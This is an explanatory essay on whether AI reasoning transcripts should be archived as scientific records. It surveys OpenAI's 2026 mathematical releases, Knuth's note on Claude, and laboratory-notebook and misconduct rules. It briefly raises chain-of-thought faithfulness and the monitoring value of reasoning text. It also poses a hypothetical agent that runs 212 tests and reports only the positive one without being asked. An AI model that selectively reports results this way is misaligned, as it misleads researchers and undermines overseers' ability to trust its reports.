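# Should AI reasoning transcripts become part of the scientific record?

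## What would it mean to archive an AI's reasoning?

Many AI systems now write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Archiving that reasoning means saving the text somewhere it will last, with enough detail about the model and the task for a later reader to use it. Scientists already use laboratory notebooks, code repositories and data archives to record how they reach results. Whether a model's reasoning should be kept alongside these records became actively debated in 2026, as AI systems began to solve famous problems. That September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, was bothered mainly by how little was said about the proof. In *A Modest Proposal*, Woit (2026) asked that anyone who gets a proof from AI agents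 also explain in detail how they used the agents.

### How the reasoning gets written

A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, and each new token depends on all the text before it. A model that must answer immediately has no room for scratch work, so a reasoning model generates that work first. *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, describes how the model restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results, drops the paths that fail, and then draws on all of this text to answer. In the guide's example, a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The model works through three divisions in one block of text, arrives at 21, and then replies in a separate block.

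Harder problems require longer reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* puts the usual range at a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. An agent, meaning a model that can also run programs and change files, repeatedly writes some reasoning, runs something and reads the output.

### Five records of one discovery

People use the word "transcript" for at least five different things, which an invented example can help distinguish. Suppose a mathematician, Ana Ruiz, wants to settle a conjecture that four colours are enough to colour the points of any network in a certain family so that no two linked points share a colour. She gives the problem to an AI agent. Two days later she has a counterexample, a network of 34 points in the family that needs five colours.

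The **prompt log** holds everything Ruiz typed and everything the agent visibly replied. One of her three messages states the conjecture. Another, sent when the agent reported that it was stuck, suggests joining two smaller networks along a shared link. The last asks for a write-up. Readers can check here whose idea the joining was. Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, wants researchers to publish such logs in full, partly so that readers can search the prompts for misconceptions that caused the software's errors.

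The **reasoning transcript** is the text the model generated for itself, say 40,000 words. In the first half, the model tries to prove the conjecture, which is false. It then turns to a near miss in a paper from the 1970s, takes up Ruiz's suggestion, tries joining two copies of the old network, miscounts the links and corrects the count.

Ruiz instead sees a four-sentence **reasoning summary**, which mentions attempts at a proof and then a construction from smaller networks. The summary omits the 1970s paper and the miscount.

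The **action log** lists what the agent did: 212 computer searches, 211 of them fruitless, and a file containing the network. K-Dense BYOK, a free research assistant, keeps a log of this kind. Every action adds one line giving the tool and its inputs, the time, the model, and the files read or written (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, *K-Dense BYOK*, 2026). Each file gets a fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents that changes if a single character changes. The agent has no tool that can write to this log, because a record it could write would not be evidence about it. The software also has the agent write a notebook of its hypotheses and decisions. A reasoning transcript is closer to the notebook than to the log, because it is also the model's output and not a record of something observed.

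The **run record** is the whole package plus the model version, settings and times. *Inspectable AI for Science* (Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues, 2026) proposes a minimum: model and version, settings, logs of prompts and interactions, outputs, and traces of human editing. The list does not include reasoning transcripts. The paper's sample "inspection card", for a literature review drafted with a small Llama model, gives the randomness setting, the length limit and a fingerprint of the input files, with a warning that a second run may still come out differently. Barnes would add a "supervision log" of every change to every file, whoever made it, since researchers also fix things by hand. If Ruiz corrected two lines of the search program herself before the last run, her prompts would not show it.

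Ruiz could not save the reasoning transcript from most of the leading models even if she wanted to. Anthropic returns a summary written by a different model, and its newest models omit even the summary unless the programmer asks for it. No setting returns the raw text. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and offers an optional summary, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes "thought summaries" condensed from the model's raw thoughts. Anthropic says it withholds the text to prevent misuse, above all distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the reasoning. According to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), OpenAI had the same commercial worry and also feared that showing the text would create pressure to clean it up in training, which would ruin it as a way to monitor the model.

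Anthropic sends back an encrypted copy of the full reasoning with each response so that a conversation can continue where it left off. Ruiz could archive that copy, but only Anthropic can decrypt it. Passing it to a colleague would not help either. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that, on several recent models, the company's servers discard reasoning that arrives from an account with no link to the one that produced it.

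The Chinese developer DeepSeek showed its R1 model's reasoning to every user. Some people choose a model because they can see its reasoning. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones wrote that he preferred DeepSeek and Kimi, another Chinese model, for mathematics because he could see how they had interpreted his question and what simplifications they had made. Sherwood (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, asked in reply whether Jones was confident that the text matched the reasoning the model had actually used. This match is called faithfulness, and experiments have given reason to doubt it.

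### What counts as the scientific record

The scientific record is the lasting, citable body of publications, data and corrections that later researchers rely on. What it includes has been changing for some time. *The Evolving Scholarly Record* (Lavoie, Childress and colleagues, 2014), a report for the library cooperative OCLC, places research outcomes at the centre, surrounded by material from the research process and its aftermath. Notes from a discussion of the scheme, *Evolving scholarly record workshop part 1*, list laboratory notebooks, computer models and protocols under process. A reasoning transcript would fit easily in that category.

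A document can fit the category without being part of the record, though. OCLC Research (2022) points out in its slides that process material is not new, but that it has lacked systematic collection and ways to cite and access it. By that test, a transcript on Ruiz's laptop is outside the scientific record, however carefully she looks after it, and so is one on a developer's server.

Provenance is the documented history of how a result came to be, including who and what contributed. For any file, Brueckner and colleagues reduce it to where the file came from and whether someone could obtain it again. Software for tracking provenance existed long before AI agents, but it mostly records which program ran on which data. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), which describes a team of agents that runs X-ray measurements under one scientist's direction, finds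 that the reasons for decisions, and the responsibility for them, are much less well covered. For Ruiz's network, older provenance software would record the search program and its version, but not why the agent stopped trying to prove the conjecture and started trying to disprove it.

### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science have standard terms for the gap between the 40,000 words and the 34-point network. The context of discovery is how an idea arose, and the context of justification is why anyone should believe it. The terms come from the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach. The idea is older, but Richardson notes in *Freedom in a Scientific Society* that Reichenbach's 1938 book, *Experience and Prediction*, did much to make it canonical. Reichenbach observed that real thinking is vague and fluctuating and often skips steps that a full argument would need, and he left the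 study of it to psychology. He thought the theory of knowledge should deal with a "rational reconstruction", an orderly substitute with every link in place. He illustrated the difference by contrasting the way a thinker finds a theorem with the way he presents it to the public.

On this view, Ruiz has to give her readers only the network. A computer can confirm in seconds that it belongs to the family and can't be coloured with four colours, and that check would be equally valid if the agent had drawn the network at random.

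The biologist and Nobel laureate Peter Medawar was much less content with the tidy version. In his BBC talk *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (Medawar, 1964), he answered yes, because the paper "misrepresents the processes of thought" behind the work, not because scientists report false facts. A typical biology paper presents its results as if the scientist had collected them with no expectations, and only afterwards asks what they might mean. In fact, the scientist started with a guess and chose the observations based on it.

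Medawar's views only partly support publishing transcripts. He wanted papers to put the discussion first and admit that hypotheses come from guesswork, but he did not ask scientists to publish their notebooks. He also made an exception for deduction, saying that a single process can both uncover a theorem and prove it. Reichenbach, however, had used mathematics to illustrate the gap between how a result is found and how it is justified, so the two men's views conflict on AI-made proofs. Ruiz's case favours Reichenbach, since her agent argues for the wrong conclusion in half of its transcript.

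The two contexts are harder to separate outside mathematics. The 211 failed searches don't weaken a counterexample. Suppose instead that the agent had run 212 statistical tests on a set of patient records and reported only the one that came out positive. Some tests will come out positive by luck, so a reader would need to know about the other 211 before deciding what to believe. In that case, the history of the discovery is part of the justification. But the relevant history is the number of tests the agent ran, which the action log records more reliably than the reasoning transcript.

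### Keeping, showing, depositing, publishing

"Archive the reasoning" can mean any of four duties, and arguments about transcripts often slide from one to another.

A duty to **keep** the record requires only that its holder not delete it. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues of Google DeepMind, in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), want the infrastructure for AI-run science to track accountability and liability, which would be hard without saved records. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) proposes building logging into research tools so that it doesn't depend on anyone's diligence. Waiting until a dispute breaks out is risky. The X-ray paper recounts how Kalinin and colleagues tried to reconstruct from microscope traces why the operators had made their choices, but could not fully recover the reasons. For a closed model, the duty to keep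 the reasoning transcript has to fall on the developer, because Ruiz never had the transcript.

Under a duty to **show** the record, its holder must provide it on request to people with a particular need, such as referees or misconduct investigators. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* argues for similar graduated access, in which businesses that use AI in critical work would get full reasoning traces, safety researchers would get enough data to test their methods of interpreting models, and regulators of high-risk systems would get decision processes they can audit. The person asking still has to trust that the holder has provided the complete, unedited original.

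To **deposit** the record is to give a copy to someone else, who can vouch for its date and contents. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, which formed to advise OpenAI on its mathematical claims, recommends putting AI-made results in scholarly repositories that no AI lab controls, with permanent identifiers and a history of changes. A transcript could be deposited in the same way, and it could be sealed so that nobody reads it until a stated condition is met.

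To **publish** the record means to let anyone read it. Barnes proposes a six-level scale for AI-assisted computing results, and its top level includes a public archive of the files, their change history and the prompt transcripts. Publishing is not always the most demanding of the four, because a company can post a transcript on its blog and later alter it or take it down, which a good repository would prevent. A lab also doesn't have to publish everything it keeps. The advisory group asks labs to make public the model's name, the prompts, the time, the estimated cost and "a (summarized) chain of thought", but not the full text.

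### The case for and the case against

The main argument for archiving is that AI-made results should be documented the way experiments are. Experimenters describe their apparatus as well as their findings, and Woit wants people who use AI agents to report which agents they used, what the training data was, and what prompts they gave and when. Others could then learn the methods, settle disputes over priority, and tell a result that took real human insight from one that took only the prompt "solve problem X". Transcripts can also make errors easier to find. According to the X-ray paper, Luo and colleagues found that failures in automated research systems were often hard to detect from the manuscript alone, and that auditors did substantially better with full traces and code. A lost transcript can't be reliably regenerated, because the same model may well respond differently to the same prompt.

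Readers of Woit's post objected that he was asking for more than mathematicians have ever had to provide. One of them, Andrew, pointed out that a proof a computer can verify is already more reproducible than most mathematical research, and that nobody expects a mathematician to make a flash of inspiration repeatable. Woit replied that reproducibility was not his point, and that mathematicians need to understand what these tools are doing to their field. His reply supports asking for an account of how people used the tools more than it supports releasing every word the model generated. A short account may be enough. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes that authors disclose what AI did by function, such as literature search, proof repair or drafting. The full text may also give a false picture of how the model got its answer, and it can expose private information or help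 a competitor copy the model. These are mostly objections to publishing the record and are much weaker as objections to keeping it, though private information is a risk wherever it is stored. The comparison with people is also weaker when applied to keeping the record, because there is no written record of a mathematician's passing thoughts to keep, whereas the agent's 40,000 words are already on a server.

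## What have AI developers released with their mathematical results?

Between May and October 2026, OpenAI published three batches of mathematical results from models that the public could not use. Each batch came with an edited or rewritten account of the model's reasoning, but OpenAI did not release the reasoning transcripts themselves. Its disclosures otherwise varied considerably. In May, it published one long account and no prompts. In October, it published prompts and summaries for ten results, but neither for the other 362. It also reported how many problems the model had tried.

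### The unit distance disproof

The May release concerned a question that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946, which is how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* gives the example of nine points, which form eight such pairs when placed in a row and twelve in a three-by-three grid. Erdős noticed that a finer grid gives more pairs. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* explains this with a grid whose neighbouring points are a fifth of a unit apart. Each point away from the edge then has 12 others at distance one instead of four, because 25 can be written both as 0² + 5² and as 3² + 4².

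Erdős got about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant, by choosing the spacing well for each n. The extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero as n grows, so the count rises only a little faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, is far higher, at around n^(4/3).

On May 20, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number.

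The points of Erdős's grid can be treated as Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. The model replaced these with the integers of larger systems called number fields. In a field of high degree, such integers form a grid in a space of many dimensions. The construction takes the grid points inside a bounded region and projects them onto the plane.

Nine mathematicians whom OpenAI had contacted about the proof, Alon, Bloom and colleagues, explain why this works in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. The number of points and the number of unit steps between them both grow exponentially with the degree. Suppose the region holds at most B^f points, where f is half the degree, and there are u^f ways to step exactly one unit from one grid point to another. Then u^f is a fixed power of B^f. As long as u exceeds a certain constant, the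 number of pairs is at least the number of points raised to some fixed power above 1. In their simplified version that power is about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, a tiny improvement but enough to refute the conjecture. One of the nine, Will Sawin of Princeton, later raised the power to 1.014. The hard part is finding fields of ever higher degree in which u stays large enough. The proof does this with class field towers, which are infinite chains of number fields, each contained in the next.

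OpenAI linked three documents to its announcement: the proof, a companion paper, and what it called an abridged version of the model's chain of thought. None of the three is the model's original output. In a footnote, Alon and colleagues explain that the model generated the proof's mathematics in one shot, and that people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the exposition. Scientific American reported that the model had produced hundreds of pages and that outside experts had seen only an edited version of its train of thought.

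The edited version runs to about 125 pages, which is unusually long for a reasoning summary. It is not entirely clear how far it departs from the original, which readers outside OpenAI do not have. "Abridged" suggests that someone cut passages and left the rest alone. Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* calls it a "rewritten summary", which might not contain any sentences the model wrote while working.

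Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist and historian of computing at Leiden University, complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about its methods, prompts, training data or computing resources. The last point is slightly overstated, because once the proof had been verified, OpenAI tested its models on the problem again with different amounts of computing and published a chart of how often they succeeded. Understanding AI points out that even with the most computing, the internal model solved the problem only half the time.

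Even a complete transcript of the successful run could not have shown readers this, because measuring how often a model fails requires a record of many runs. But the chart covers one problem, and OpenAI had tested the model on what it described only as a collection of Erdős problems. It did not say how many problems were in the collection or how many of the model's proofs were wrong. In the companion paper, Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard warned that people could easily draw incorrect conclusions from the result without knowing about all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

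### What mathematicians found in the edited reasoning

Even from the edited text, the companion authors learned things that were not in the proof. A reader of the proof may well wonder how anyone would think to connect dots on a page with number fields. Alon and colleagues quote a passage that suggests an answer. The model had noted that the best arrangements can in principle always be described with algebraic numbers, though perhaps of enormous degree. It then raised the possibility that the enormous degree was "a source of possible counterexamples", and continued: "Number fields deserve a closer look." A polished proof doesn't need such a remark, and most authors would leave it out.

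Arul Shankar, a number theorist, wrote that a significant majority of the model's thoughts were attempts to build a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture was true. The model went quickly through ideas from many areas, then became methodical once it reached the crucial one, in a paragraph that begins "Suppose optimistically that...". Shankar took this as evidence of some mixture of good intuition, willingness to try long shots, and a predisposition towards constructions. By contrast, Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, admitted in the same paper that he had thought a little about the problem and that it had never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture.

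However, abridging the text could have changed the proportions Shankar observed. Whoever shortened it had to decide how many failed attempts to keep. If they cut failed proofs more readily than failed constructions, the majority he noticed would partly reflect the editing.

Gowers ran into a related difficulty when he tried to judge how hard the result had been. He proposed measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. For this proof, the hints might begin with "look for a counterexample" and "take the best known construction and generalize it", and then suggest using fields of increasing degree. His impression was that the full list would be fairly short. He also asked whether AI might search through possible hints much less efficiently than people do, which would leave people with an advantage on harder proofs. He saw no obvious sign of such waste in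 the chain of thought, but allowed that a lot more "actual thought" could lie behind each step. The missing pages might have helped him, since most evidence of wasted effort is material that an editor would cut first.

The text contained only a hint about a smaller point. The model had built its tower of fields in steps of degree three, although the mathematicians found steps of degree two simpler to write down. They looked for the reason and found one line about possible "nuisances" with degree two, but still called the reason unclear. Victor Wang, another co-author, thought the text probably indicated that the model had drawn on papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna about such towers, which bears on who should get credit.

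The companion paper may have been the most useful explanatory document in the release. It simplified the argument, placed it among earlier results and described why people had missed it, work that a raw transcript would not have replaced. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, wrote that the AI's original proof was completely valid but that OpenAI's researchers and the outside mathematicians had improved it significantly.

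### August: ten proofs and ten narrations

The May proof came without a version that a computer could check. It was later translated into Lean, a language that lets software check every step of a proof. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, the original was 18 pages long and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

OpenAI's next batch included Lean proofs from the start. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of Astra, the company's next major model. The results included tighter limits on how densely spheres can be packed in high dimensions, the first non-sofic groups (groups that simpler, finite ones cannot approximate in a particular way), and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture. People prepared the manuscripts with the same model's help, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean.

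For each solution, OpenAI also released what it called a model's narration of its thinking process. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote that in this document the model "reconstructs how the proof came together" from reasoning traces that OpenAI had not published. The narrations are further from the transcripts than abridgements would be. The model wrote them after the successful route was known, so they resemble Reichenbach's rational reconstruction more than a notebook. Willison found the release decently transparent but wanted to see the prompts.

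OpenAI wrote that the total number of tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of one of its commercial models. Willison took this to mean $2,000 per problem, while Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* took it as the total for all ten, which fits OpenAI's wording better. Either way, the figure covers the problems that the model solved.

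Willison noticed that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had failed to solve. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI confirming that the company had tried other major problems without success, and adding that it had not spent much on each. Brown gave no number. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour from San Francisco that the team had tried about 500 problems, which would mean a success rate of about 2%. The rumour may be wrong, but OpenAI had published nothing that would let anyone correct it. Sichu Lu, replying to Brown, hoped that the company was keeping a record of everything that went wrong, since this might be worth more to the future of mathematics than the successes.

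Withholding the prompts was a choice, as a release from Anthropic a few days earlier illustrates. Anthropic had used its Claude Mythos Preview model to look for weaknesses in cryptography. Willison reports that the work used $100,000 of tokens, and he was able to quote from the prompts. One asked for "proper research to find genuinely hard findings", with the misspelling left in, which is some evidence that the prompt is quoted as typed.

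Specialists found that two of the most exciting results in OpenAI's August announcement used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, Scientific American reported. OpenAI had described the problems as having seen no progress for at least a decade. It soon changed the announcement's wording and said it would make small updates to the paper.

### October: 722 papers

On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts about 372 open problems to GitHub, a website for sharing code and documents. The company had consulted the advisory group on mathematics and AI about how to release them. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it promised more detail than before about how it had obtained the results.

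Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gave the fullest independent breakdown. It reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and claimed progress on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. That is still a very large number of results, but the rate is well below the 45% success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and solutions of special cases for another 27%. Most of the results were general proofs, and only 78 were counterexamples like the one in May.

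About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. A Lean proof shows that the argument establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem as mathematicians understand it. Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this for the collection as a whole.

They were more comfortable with the most celebrated paper, which concerns the Riemann zeta function. The points where this function equals zero determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved in 199 pages that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis is the stronger claim that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. The formal statement of the October result is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematical library, so there was little room for a mistake or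 a trick in the wording.

OpenAI disclosed much less about the model's process than about its proofs. It published prompts and reasoning summaries for ten of the 372 results, or fewer than 3%. For the others, readers can study the finished paper and perhaps its Lean proof, but can learn almost nothing about how the model found the result. OpenAI selected the ten, so they may not be typical.

Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported OpenAI's statement that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. If that's right, most of the 372 prompt logs contain only one human message, and publishing all the missing prompts would have taken little space. OpenAI may have withheld them for reasons other than length, such as not wanting to reveal how it gets the best out of its models.

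OpenAI said the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimated this at 1 million to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000. Even at the low end, a transcript would be many times longer than the 40,000 words in Ana Ruiz's invented example, so there is a reasonable case for adding a summary for readers. But that doesn't explain why 362 results have no summary.

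The average is per result, so it leaves out whatever OpenAI spent on the roughly 3,600 problems where the model made no progress. It can also hide large differences among the successes. OpenAI noted that the zeta function paper did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues took this to mean that the paper needed far more than three hours. Still, the typical result was cheap compared with OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which cost millions of dollars, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

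Leech and colleagues objected that OpenAI was "spuriously" calling the ten summaries "reasoning traces", when they were compressed accounts of the model's attempts. The objection is sound, because researchers commonly use "reasoning trace" for the text that a model generates as it works. Someone who took the label literally might count the dead ends in a summary, or study its wording, and wrongly believe that they were studying the model. OpenAI's announcement described the documents more accurately, as summaries of the model's reasoning.

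### Corrections and protests

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on October 7, a day after releasing them, because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. The Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026), adds that OpenAI attached an explanation of the flaw to each withdrawn paper and revised 14 others. The revisions included repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying assumptions and fixing one outdated citation.

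The 17 changed papers are a little over 2% of the 722, and Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in frontier mathematics. The figure is a minimum, because readers had barely started. One error also spread to other papers, which is more worrying because many of the manuscripts depend on one another. For example, the model's paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers argues that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its proof depends on two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either result when Leech and colleagues wrote.

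OpenAI handled the corrections fairly openly. It lists them in a public history file, and a spokesperson told reporters that the company would fix mistakes promptly and withdraw any paper it could not repair. For anyone building on these results, a dated list of what changed and why is probably more useful than a summary of the reasoning. OpenAI controls the repository, but it said it was still exploring alternatives hosted by the mathematical community.

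The Association for Human Mathematics, an independent group of professional mathematicians who want to protect the subject as a human pursuit, objected to the whole project. In its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), which Terence Tao reposted on his blog, the association wrote that mathematicians had not asked for this work. It called the release of more than 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" rather than of scholarship, and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The association also accused the company of ignoring the advisory group's central request to stop testing advanced problems on internal models. OpenAI says it needs to keep evaluating those models on mathematics to speed up the development of scientific tools.

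Publishing every prompt and transcript for all 4,000 problems would not have satisfied the association, because OpenAI would still have chosen the problems and flooded the field with answers. TechSpot reported that some mathematicians questioned whether they could build on the findings without access to the model that produced them. Transcripts could partly address this complaint by giving mathematicians more to examine, but they still couldn't question the model or run it on a related problem.

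### Claude's Cycles

A good account can convey a lot without a full transcript, as an example from outside the companies shows. In February 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth published *Claude's Cycles*, a short note about a problem he had been working on for several weeks. The problem concerns m³ points, each labelled with three numbers from 0 to m − 1. Three arrows leave every point, one for each number, and each arrow leads to the point where that number is 1 higher, or 0 if it was m − 1. The task is to divide all the arrows into three loops that each pass through every point exactly once. Knuth's friend Filip Stappers gave the problem to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which found a construction that works for every odd m. Knuth then proved that it works.

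Stappers had told the model to update a file of progress notes after every program it ran, so Knuth could retell the search in order, with extracts from the notes, up to the 31st exploration, where the answer appeared. Knuth included approaches that failed. He also reported that Stappers had to restart the session after errors, lost some earlier results, and repeatedly had to remind the model to keep its notes, and that the case of even m remained unsolved in that session.

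The notes are the model's own output and, like a transcript, could be wrong about why it did something. Their advantage over OpenAI's August narrations is that the model wrote them during the search, before it had found a path that worked. Knuth's method is limited because it needs an interested expert to spend time on each result, and OpenAI released 372 results in one day.

| Result | Prompts | Reasoning | Compute | Failures reported |
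|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's Cycles (Knuth, February 2026) | Problem and some instructions quoted | Expert's retelling, with extracts from notes the model made during the search | 31 explorations | Failed approaches described; even case unsolved |
| Unit distance disproof (OpenAI, May 2026) | None | Edited account of about 125 pages | Chart of success rate against computing budget | About half of attempts at the largest budget; no count for other problems |
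| Ten results (OpenAI, August 2026) | None | Narration for each, composed by a model afterwards | About $2,000 of tokens for the solutions | Researcher confirmed that there were some; no count |
| 372 problems (OpenAI, October 2026) | For ten results | Summaries for the same ten | Average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result | About 4,000 problems tried; three papers withdrawn and 14 revised within days |

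## What do laboratory notebook rules already require?

OpenAI could choose what to release with its proofs because mathematics has no general rule about recording how a proof came about. Laboratory scientists have worked under such rules for decades. Drug regulators, patent courts and research fraud investigators all rely on records of how people did their work, and each has had to decide what makes a record trustworthy. They were not thinking of AI agents but had already faced the main difficulties, such as missing records and records that someone tidied up afterwards.

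### What makes a notebook page evidence

A laboratory notebook helps a researcher remember what she did months earlier, but the traditional rules exist mostly because she may also need it as evidence for people who don't trust her. She writes in ink in a bound book with numbered pages, so that nobody can add or remove a page without leaving a trace. She writes and dates each entry on the day of the work, and crosses out mistakes with a single line so that the original stays readable. She signs each page, and where a patent may be at stake, a colleague who understands the work but took no part in it signs as a witness. Her employer keeps the book for a set period, often long after she has left.

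Recording work on the day it is done matters because the researcher doesn't yet know how the experiment will turn out, so she can't adjust her account to fit the result. A raw reasoning transcript would pass this test, but the narrations OpenAI published in August would not, because the model wrote them after it had the proofs.

### The ALCOA principles

The best-known standard for such records, ALCOA, comes from drug manufacturing. It stands for the principles that data should be attributable, legible, contemporaneously recorded, original or a true copy, and accurate. *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) explains how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies ALCOA to a factory's tests and production records. CGMP, or current good manufacturing practice, is the minimum legal standard for making medicines. The FDA's guidance is advisory, but each ALCOA principle corresponds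 to requirements in binding regulations. Britain's medicines regulator published guidance on the same principles in 2018, according to LexisNexis' *Data Integrity Risk Management for Life Sciences Companies*.

No regulator has applied ALCOA to the reasoning behind an AI-made proof, but it is easy to see roughly how a transcript would do.

| Principle | What the FDA expects of a drug maker | How a raw reasoning transcript would do |
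|---|---|---|
| Attributable | A named individual for each activity | Names a model and an account, but no person wrote it |
| Legible | Readable records for the whole retention period | Plain text passes; the encrypted copy that Anthropic returns does not |
| Contemporaneous | Documentation at the time of the activity | Passes, because the model generates it during the work |
| Original | The original record or a true copy | Passes if the developer saves the text itself; a reasoning summary fails |
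| Accurate | Review for errors and completeness | May be a perfect copy of what the model wrote and still misdescribe what the model did |

Records produced by an AI agent are hard to attribute. Pharmastate Academy's *Data Integrity*, a training page for the drug industry, allows the originator of a record to be a person or a computer system, so a model could be named as the sole originator. The FDA, however, suggests that companies ask whether they can attribute each activity to a specific individual. For an AI agent, that would presumably be the person who launched it, who may not have read any of its reasoning.

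The FDA also expects companies to keep the information that gives a record its meaning. Its example is the number 23, which is useless unless the reader knows it means 23 milligrams. For a transcript, the equivalent would include the model version and settings.

The rules also require an audit trail, a time-stamped, computer-generated log that shows who created, changed or deleted a record. The FDA gives the example of liquid chromatography, which separates the ingredients of a mixture and plots each one as a peak. An analyst can make the peaks look smaller or larger by redrawing the baseline under them on a screen. The audit trail should therefore include the analyst's name, the time of the run, the settings, and the details of any reprocessing, and the company should document why the analyst reprocessed the data.

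Regulated laboratories must also keep records of their failures. When a company decides whether to release a batch of medicine, it can exclude a bad test result only if it documents a scientific reason, and it must keep the original result on file with the report justifying the exclusion. If OpenAI had followed this standard in October, it would have had to keep records for the roughly 3,600 problems on which its model made no progress, as well as for the 372 it announced. It may well have kept those records but hasn't published them.

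The US has a separate rule for electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, which the FDA finalised in 1997. It applies to records that other FDA regulations require. Under Part 11, a change to a record must not hide what was there before. An electronic signature must show the signer's name, the time, and what the signature means, such as authorship, review or approval. A developer could easily meet the first requirement with a reasoning transcript. The signature requirement would be harder to meet, because the signer would have to decide what she was vouching for.

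### When missing records count as misconduct

Most academic laboratories don't make medicines, so ALCOA doesn't bind them. In the United States, many are instead subject to 42 CFR Part 93, which covers misconduct in biomedical and behavioural research that the Public Health Service funds. The Department of Health and Human Services' revised text, *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), governs allegations that institutions receive from January 1, 2026. It defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism committed intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and it excludes honest error.

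HHS defines a research record as a paper or electronic record of the data or results of a scientific inquiry. An earlier definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), gave laboratory records as an example but did not mention notebooks or raw data. The revised definition lists both, along with processed data, manuscripts, online content and reports of lab meetings. It does not list prompt logs or reasoning transcripts, but HHS says the examples are not exhaustive.

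Whether a reasoning transcript belongs on the list is debatable. HHS includes research proposals and lab meeting reports, which consist largely of plans and opinions, so a model's notes on what to try next could also qualify, even though they are neither data nor results. The Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases for HHS, favours this broader reading in its *Guidance on Research Records* (2025). It wants investigators to secure "whatever the researcher used to generate data, document results, and draw conclusions", and an AI agent that analysed the data would fit that description. The office also wants raw files with their metadata, "not just a screenshot or other replica", and a reasoning summary is closer to a replica than to a raw file.

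HHS treats missing records as evidence of misconduct in two situations: when the accused researcher intentionally or knowingly destroyed them after learning of the allegation, and when she claims to have them but refuses to hand them over. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, still carried this wording in August 2026. A missing record alone does not require an institution to find misconduct, but HHS added that institutions may still draw adverse inferences from other facts where appropriate.

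In the earlier example, an agent runs 212 statistical tests on patient records and reports only the one that came out positive. If a university biologist with a federal grant had asked for this analysis, a colleague might accuse her of falsification, which includes omitting results so that the record misrepresents the research. The action log would show the 212 tests. The prompt log might show whether she had told the agent to keep going until it got a positive result, which would help establish her intent. If she deleted either log after hearing of the accusation, the deletion would count against her. If her software had automatically deleted the logs months before anyone complained, neither provision would apply.

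The agent's reasoning transcript might also help, for example by showing that the agent dropped the other 211 results without being asked. But if the biologist used a closed model, she never had the transcript, so she cannot destroy it or refuse to provide it. Her university must take "all reasonable and practical steps" to obtain the records it needs, and could ask the developer for the transcript. Part 93 applies to institutions that apply for or receive Public Health Service support, though, so a developer without such funding could probably decline.

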